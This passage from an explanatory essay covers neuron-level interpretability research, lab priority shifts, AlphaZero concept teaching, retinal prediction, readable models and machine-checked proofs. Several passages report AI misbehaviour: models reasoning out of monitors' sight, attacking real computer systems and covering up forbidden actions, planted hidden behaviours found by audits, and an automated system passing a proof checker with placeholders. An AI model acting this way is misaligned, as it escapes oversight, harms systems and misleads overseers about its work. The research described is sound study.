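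Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, using the same data and number of parameters. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judges 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

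An earlier experiment on vision models was less encouraging. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, based on more than 130,000 responses from people. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than the original Inception, and the newest seemed harder. The two results can both be right, since Cammarata retrained one design and studied its neurons at length, while Zimmermann's participants judged other designs from a few pictures. Still, a vision model that performs better isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

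Cammarata describes a process in language models that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another example from his essay, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a neuron responded to "pr" but also to strings of encoded characters and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

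### What the percentages measure

The details support thezvi's objection that the essay's figures can't be compared directly. Press reports often set them side by side, as if the share of interpretable neurons had jumped from 1.7 per cent to 70 or 90 per cent.

| | 2023 project | New sample | New audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
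| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | Description predicts activations well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The 1.7 per cent comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, then used each description to simulate that neuron's activations. About 5,200 neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activations. A neuron could fail this test because it had no clear meaning, or because GPT-4 described or simulated it badly.

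Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning when Cammarata examined them with modern AI tools. With a sample of that size, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about four percentage points. But the standard changed along with the tools. The 2023 score measured how well a particular description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new figure rests on a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. To separate the effect of better tools from that of an easier standard, someone would have to score the new descriptions by the 2023 method.

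The figure of about 90 per cent comes from a different model and counts a different unit. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal signal. In Qwen3-32B and most other recent models, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add a multiple of w or subtract one. These are the neuron's two poles, and they may have different jobs. If 90 per cent of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ. In GPT-2 XL the activation can't fall below about −0.17, so nearly all of a neuron's effect comes from its positive pole.

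Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He estimates that another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related functions and that 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. He warns that the shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone regards as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. When he counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were fairly small. He thinks a single score matters less than why several things share a neuron.

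### The objections

thezvi collects reactions from OpenAI employees who thought the essay might be a historic moment, while many interpretability researchers found it good but unremarkable. Nanda, who now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted by IBTimes UK.

One of his objections is that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it also responds to "do it yourself", so the grouping isn't arbitrary. But someone who knew only the label "iy" wouldn't predict that response. thezvi quotes Cammarata as saying that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is reasonable for judging whether training mixes concepts at random,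 but it helps less in judging how much a person must write down to predict what the neuron does, because every offshoot needs its own entry.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. He imagines that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that someone could label both neurons accurately and still not know what they do together.

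### What the technical work found

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They partly address the complaint about loose definitions by grouping the circuits that activate a neuron into modes. A neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions, the kind of check that Méloux and colleagues ask for.

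Tigges and colleagues score their descriptions by detection, simulation, mode classification and input synthesis. In input synthesis, someone writes new text from the description to see whether the neuron activates. This is a demanding test because it doesn't rely on texts already known to activate the neuron. But all four tests are about individual neurons, so a perfect score would show that people can predict when a neuron activates without showing that they can predict what the model will say.

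The sparsity result comes from an experiment that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the paper tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. The experiment left intact one expert that processes every token.

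All of the paper's sparsity figures come from that one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons each model must keep per token to stop its loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons kept per token rises about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 287,000, based on the models' published dimensions.

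In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested neurons in another way, looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, which explains a combination that would otherwise look arbitrary. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John.

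Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. That supports Cammarata's view, though a neuron can still represent different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. So the model spreads a fact over many neurons, but a person can still recognise it in them.

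The new work shows that many neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed, which weakens the case for always using an autoencoder first. Superposition may still occur in these models, because a network could have mostly readable neurons and still store some rare features in overlapping directions, like those in the pentagon.

### From labels to behaviour

At ten words per neuron, a complete set of labels for GPT-2 XL would come to about 3 million words and take about 215 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so reading ten words for each of a neuron's two poles would take around 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A team could divide up the reading, and software could search the labels. They would be feasible as a reference work, but nobody could hold them all in mind as a rule.

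Explaining how the labelled parts combine is harder. The 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but the labels alone aren't enough to identify the ones that do. For the largest Gemma 3 model, writing ten words about each of the 287,000 neurons used to process one token would take almost 3 million words, and would explain only a single step in writing an answer. Much shorter summaries may be possible, since many neurons could be doing the same job.

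thezvi quotes Cammarata's answer to this, which is that understanding compounds. As in a crossword, each neuron that someone has explained limits what the neighbouring ones can be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as deception. This is the most speculative part of his case. Tigges and colleagues include two case studies of how circuits keep a neuron's different meanings apart, and the addition circuits of the previous section are further examples, but these explain particular mechanisms and not a whole model.

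The evidence on predicting behaviour is mostly indirect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The labels therefore capture something real, but training a classifier without trying to understand how it works is usually still better for detection.

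Shone and Dunlap come closest to predicting behaviour in their work on audits. They took models deliberately fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, including cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Such an audit is much easier because the auditor has the original model for comparison and a planted behaviour to find. Predicting what an ordinary model will do in an unfamiliar situation is a much more open problem.

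### Why two teams stopped aiming for a full account

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability. The team defines this as trying to directly solve problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, choosing those where it has a comparative advantage, and measuring progress by experiment.

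The emphasis on measurement reflects experience with autoencoders. Earlier in 2025 the same team had published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks. For instance, a simple linear classifier on the model's raw signals detected harmful intent in users' requests better than one that used autoencoder features. Researchers can improve an autoencoder's reconstructions for years without learning whether its features are useful, but they can find out quickly by testing the features on a practical task.

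Anthropic's team gave different reasons a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes, at other levels of detail, how models think.

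Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. First, people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, models have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

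An investigator can answer that question without describing the whole model, just as a doctor can find the cause of a fever without explaining every cell. In giving its reasons, neither team claimed that a full account is impossible. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, and Shone and Dunlap published their work on neurons ten days before its announcement.

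## What can people do with a rule that nobody can state?

When a model is useful but nobody can state its rule, people can try to learn the rule from examples of the model's decisions, replace the model with one they can read, or keep it and rely on testing. In mathematics, they can also have a computer check each answer.

### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search then explores what might follow. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lack, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

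They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal signals. To find one, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers in a position with continuations that its search considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's signals at the same step of the two lines, they look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so a useful v has to score the preferred line higher by some margin. Suppose the network had only two signals, worth 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 2 in the rejected one, and the margin were 1. The answer is v = (0.5, 0), which ignores the second signal. Other positions in which the same v favours AlphaZero's choice then serve as puzzles that illustrate the concept.

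Many of these directions describe something familiar, or something that applies to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them:

- They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.
- To check that a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full version's move in under 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
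- To check for novelty, they tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive. The novelty check shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster could still know the idea but rarely get to use it. In the teaching check, the earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, even when the final test used random positions. So the puzzles may have been better training material in general, as well as illustrating a particular concept.

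### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The results below are anonymous.

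| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if each of the 13 concepts counts as one observation, gains on eight and losses on two imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

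The paper describes no comparison group, such as players who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions instead. Randomly assigning the puzzles to the two rounds prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with so few puzzles the second round could have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, accept this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it.

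One example shows what a grandmaster might have learned. White's natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

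Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, but warn that this may not capture it fully. A reader with only that description could not solve the puzzles. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, a person can apply part of AlphaZero's rule without running AlphaZero, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

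One concept that did not transfer involved giving up material in exchange for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed to have a reply that kept the extra material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

### Do strong networks think in human concepts?

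Teaching is probably easier when a network's concepts are close to those people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal signals, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, reports less encouraging results for another network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The team trained classifiers to tell from the network's signals whether a position showed one of six textbook concepts, such as control of the centre. Linear classifiers were right 70 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent by the fifteenth of 18. The researchers conclude that the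 network's later representations become alien to people.

A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers only have to choose a move, so they can discard information that the choice no longer needs. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is ahead, where information about individual pieces was somewhat harder to recover. They also found that human concepts remained easy to detect in AlphaZero's final layers. For concepts from the same collection of expert-labelled positions that Lomasov's team used, about 90 per cent of comparisons on new positions were correct. The two measures aren't identical, but human concepts evidently don't have to fade in the late layers of a strong network.

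Lomasov and colleagues also tested their classifiers on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of classifier. They take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained the classifiers on ordinary chess, so the distribution shift may have affected the classifiers rather than the network.

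Language models might make better teachers, because they can answer questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should track what a person knows and adapt its explanations to match. A chess model could invent a word for a new concept, set puzzles slightly too hard for the player, and discuss the player's mistakes. Their examples are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model, especially a deceptive one. Even an honest-sounding account can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition after using a different one.

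### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

In one medical case, researchers turned a network's unexplained success into signs that doctors could learn. Poplin, Corrado and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average, and sex with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from these photographs.

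Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got only 0.80, using 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of patients. So networks can predict sex from these photographs, but how well they do so depends a good deal on the patients.

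Researchers then looked for signs that a person could use. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a model that predicts sex from a weighted sum of measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around the disc. People can read this model, and it reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Compared with men, women had a more oval disc, more green and blue in the image, and an artery that ran closer to the centre of vision.

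Parsa Delavari and colleagues went further in 2023 by using a network to suggest the signs. They looked at images that highlighted the regions the network relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these held up in a second set of photographs, and five held up again in a third. In men's eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy had been at chance level and improved significantly.

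This is stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of the highlighted regions, because nine of the 14 hypotheses failed at some stage. It doesn't give the network's full rule, though. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between 0.78 and 0.97 comes from undiscovered signs, from combinations of known ones, or from the different groups of patients. But the researchers got further than Gichoya's team did with race in X-rays.

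A similar approach may have produced a new marker for Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of biology, reported on a model that detects the disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. The model's internal signals suggested that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Laboratories can measure these lengths directly, so the researchers built a simpler classifier from them. They reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

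That result makes the explanation more credible, because the cue was useful without the original model. But fragment lengths can also change with other illnesses and with how staff handle the blood, so a difference between groups of patients could have causes unrelated to Alzheimer's. Other laboratories would need to confirm the finding in larger groups before doctors could use it for diagnosis.

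### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that explaining an unreadable model after training is often the wrong goal. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees misdescribes the model in those cases. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended building a readable model from the start, and she disputed the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate.

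Rudin's argument starts from the fact that many different models usually predict about equally well. Breiman had called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the test often can't separate models that differ by a point. She reasoned that a large set of near-equal models is likely to include one simple enough to read.

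Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, and it produced one that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
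- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences;
- the person has more than three earlier offences.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Both methods were wrong about roughly a third of defendants, so matching COMPAS doesn't make the list a fair or even a good way to treat them. But anyone can see what the list uses and argue about it.

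Wider evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum, for medical predictions. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. One likely reason is noise. If chance largely determines who falls ill, a model gains little from fine detail. On larger and less noisy tables, methods that combine hundreds of decision trees often do better, but people can't read that many trees.

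The Rashomon argument is therefore a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The random rule with 17 relevant inputs, described earlier, is a counterexample. A program can learn it almost perfectly, but it almost certainly has no short description, even an approximate one, so none of its accurate models would be short, however many there are. Rudin's claim depends on real problems rarely being like this, so someone has to check it for each kind of problem.

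### Readable models for images and language

Images are harder because each column of data is a pixel, which means nothing on its own. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) that readable models now perform about as well as powerful unreadable ones, and they cite work on images among their examples. They call a model interpretable to a particular user if that user reaches the same answer as the model when given the input translated into familiar terms. A model can meet this standard for only some inputs, and for an expert but not a beginner.

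Checking a rule on every possible input is infeasible for pictures. Even at 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible images. Barbiero and colleagues recommend first reducing the image to a small number of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped wing, give only 1,024 combinations to check.

The reduction leaves part of the problem unsolved, though. A person can read the rule that goes from "striped wing" to a species, but a neural network still has to determine from the pixels whether the wing is striped. If it uses the background instead, the readable rule will give a clear explanation based on a false premise. Rudin's group has tried another approach, in which a network displays similar parts of training pictures to explain its answer. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can rate two patches as similar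 when people see no resemblance, and that slight noise or image compression can change its comparisons.

No readable language model can compete with the leading ones. OpenAI's attempt in November 2025 shows how much developers currently have to give up to make a model readable. Its researchers trained small transformers to predict computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do a simple task.

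One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could describe the whole mechanism. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another signals whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. The network could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the mechanism, but not when they removed the few connections within it. Across their tasks, the mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

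But these sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading models have many thousands of times more. Even if a future version of the method needs much less computing power, a larger readable model could still have too many small mechanisms for anyone to understand together, as with the neuron labels in the previous section.

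### Relying on tests, as medicine does

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both because patients improved. London concluded that a carefully tested but unexplained model can be acceptable, and that insisting on an explanation could harm patients if it meant using a less accurate system. His argument gives a practical reason to accept the inexplicable, much as Weinberger does.

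London also warned that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so even a convincing explanation needs to be tested. A well-known case from heart medicine supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did so, but in a trial of two of them, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

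Rudin's main worry about unreadable models is that their errors can go unnoticed. In one of her examples, from the 2018 California wildfires, a commercial model reported ideal air quality in places where people were finding ash on their cars. Similarly, a wrong entry in a defendant's record can change a COMPAS score without the defendant or the judge being able to tell.

A project on pneumonia in the 1990s shows how an error can survive testing. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which wrote its rules out in words, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This was true of those records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved them. If a hospital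 had followed the rule and sent such patients home, they would not have received that care.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. More test cases from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction was correct for them. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model, which adds up a separate effect for each factor and for some pairs of factors, could be about as accurate on pneumonia data as more complex models. Doctors could see the asthma effect in it and remove it.

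The asthma case doesn't refute London's argument, because a score on old records isn't equivalent to a drug trial. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and record what happens to them. The equivalent for a model would be to let it guide the care of some patients, under close supervision, and compare their outcomes with those of others. Such a trial could show that patients with asthma were doing badly, but only after some had come to harm that reading the model could have prevented.

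People can also miss errors in a rule they can read. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its simple formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to take in. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. When experts don't know what to expect, as with the sex differences in retinal photographs, a wrong rule may seem as plausible to them as a right one.

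### What a test leaves out

If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate on cases of that kind is very probably below one in 1,000. But a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of being absent from such a test. The result also doesn't guarantee a similar error rate at another hospital, with a new camera or after a change in how doctors treat the disease.

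Korot and colleagues, for example, trained a model on retinal photographs from the UK Biobank, and it was 86.5 per cent accurate on new images from the same collection. On 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital, accuracy dropped to 78.6 per cent. It was still 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes at that hospital, so nearly all of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, where accuracy was 69.4 per cent.

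The researchers could explain the drop because they thought to separate the photographs by disease. They inferred from the drop that the model depends on the fovea. Anyone who knew this beforehand could have predicted the failure without waiting for a new set of patients. Even a partial statement of a rule can therefore show where to test. Without one, a team has to guess which differences between patients might matter, and monitor the model's results once it is in use.

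Monitoring works best when the right answer is known soon, as it is for a weather forecast. If a model recommends against treatment and the patient dies five years later, it may be hard to tell whether the recommendation was wrong. Drugs raise the same difficulty, but the chemical in a tablet doesn't change from year to year. Developers often update a model, and each update may change its rule.

### Answers that a computer can check

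Some answers are easy to check even when nobody knows what rule a program used to find them. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers.

A machine-checked proof can also establish a general statement. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Unlike a test, a valid proof covers every case in the statement, including cases nobody has tried.

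People can have good reason to accept a proof they don't understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to work out how far someone can colour the whole numbers red or blue without three of the same colour satisfying a² + b² = c². This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The original proof of impossibility filled about 200 terabytes, which would take a person more than 200,000 years to read. A separate program verified it, but the proof gives little idea why the limit is 7,824.

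The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose an author mistakenly defines "prime" so that every whole number counts as prime. The computer will then accept a very short proof that there are infinitely many primes, because every step is valid even though the theorem is really about whole numbers.

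Something similar happened after an OpenAI model solved a famous problem in geometry in May 2026. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit in 1946, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Park describes two attempts to put the argument into Lean. In one, an automated system lacked the advanced number theory it needed and filled the gaps with placeholders, so the checker accepted the code even though the code proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the proof only by assuming two deep theorems that nobody had yet written in Lean.

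Assuming known theorems is legitimate if the authors say so, and mathematicians have good reasons to believe these two. But only someone who understands the subject can tell a placeholder from a well-established theorem. Nine mathematicians also checked the original argument by hand, then simplified and improved it. Their work gave others ideas to use on new problems, which a checker's acceptance alone would not have done.

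Park recommends that AI systems doing important reasoning give their crucial claims in a form that computers can check. This would help most where people can define success exactly, as they can for much of mathematics and some software, and much less with a diagnosis. A proof could show that a program calculates a dose correctly from a formula, but only evidence from patients can show that the formula is right for them.
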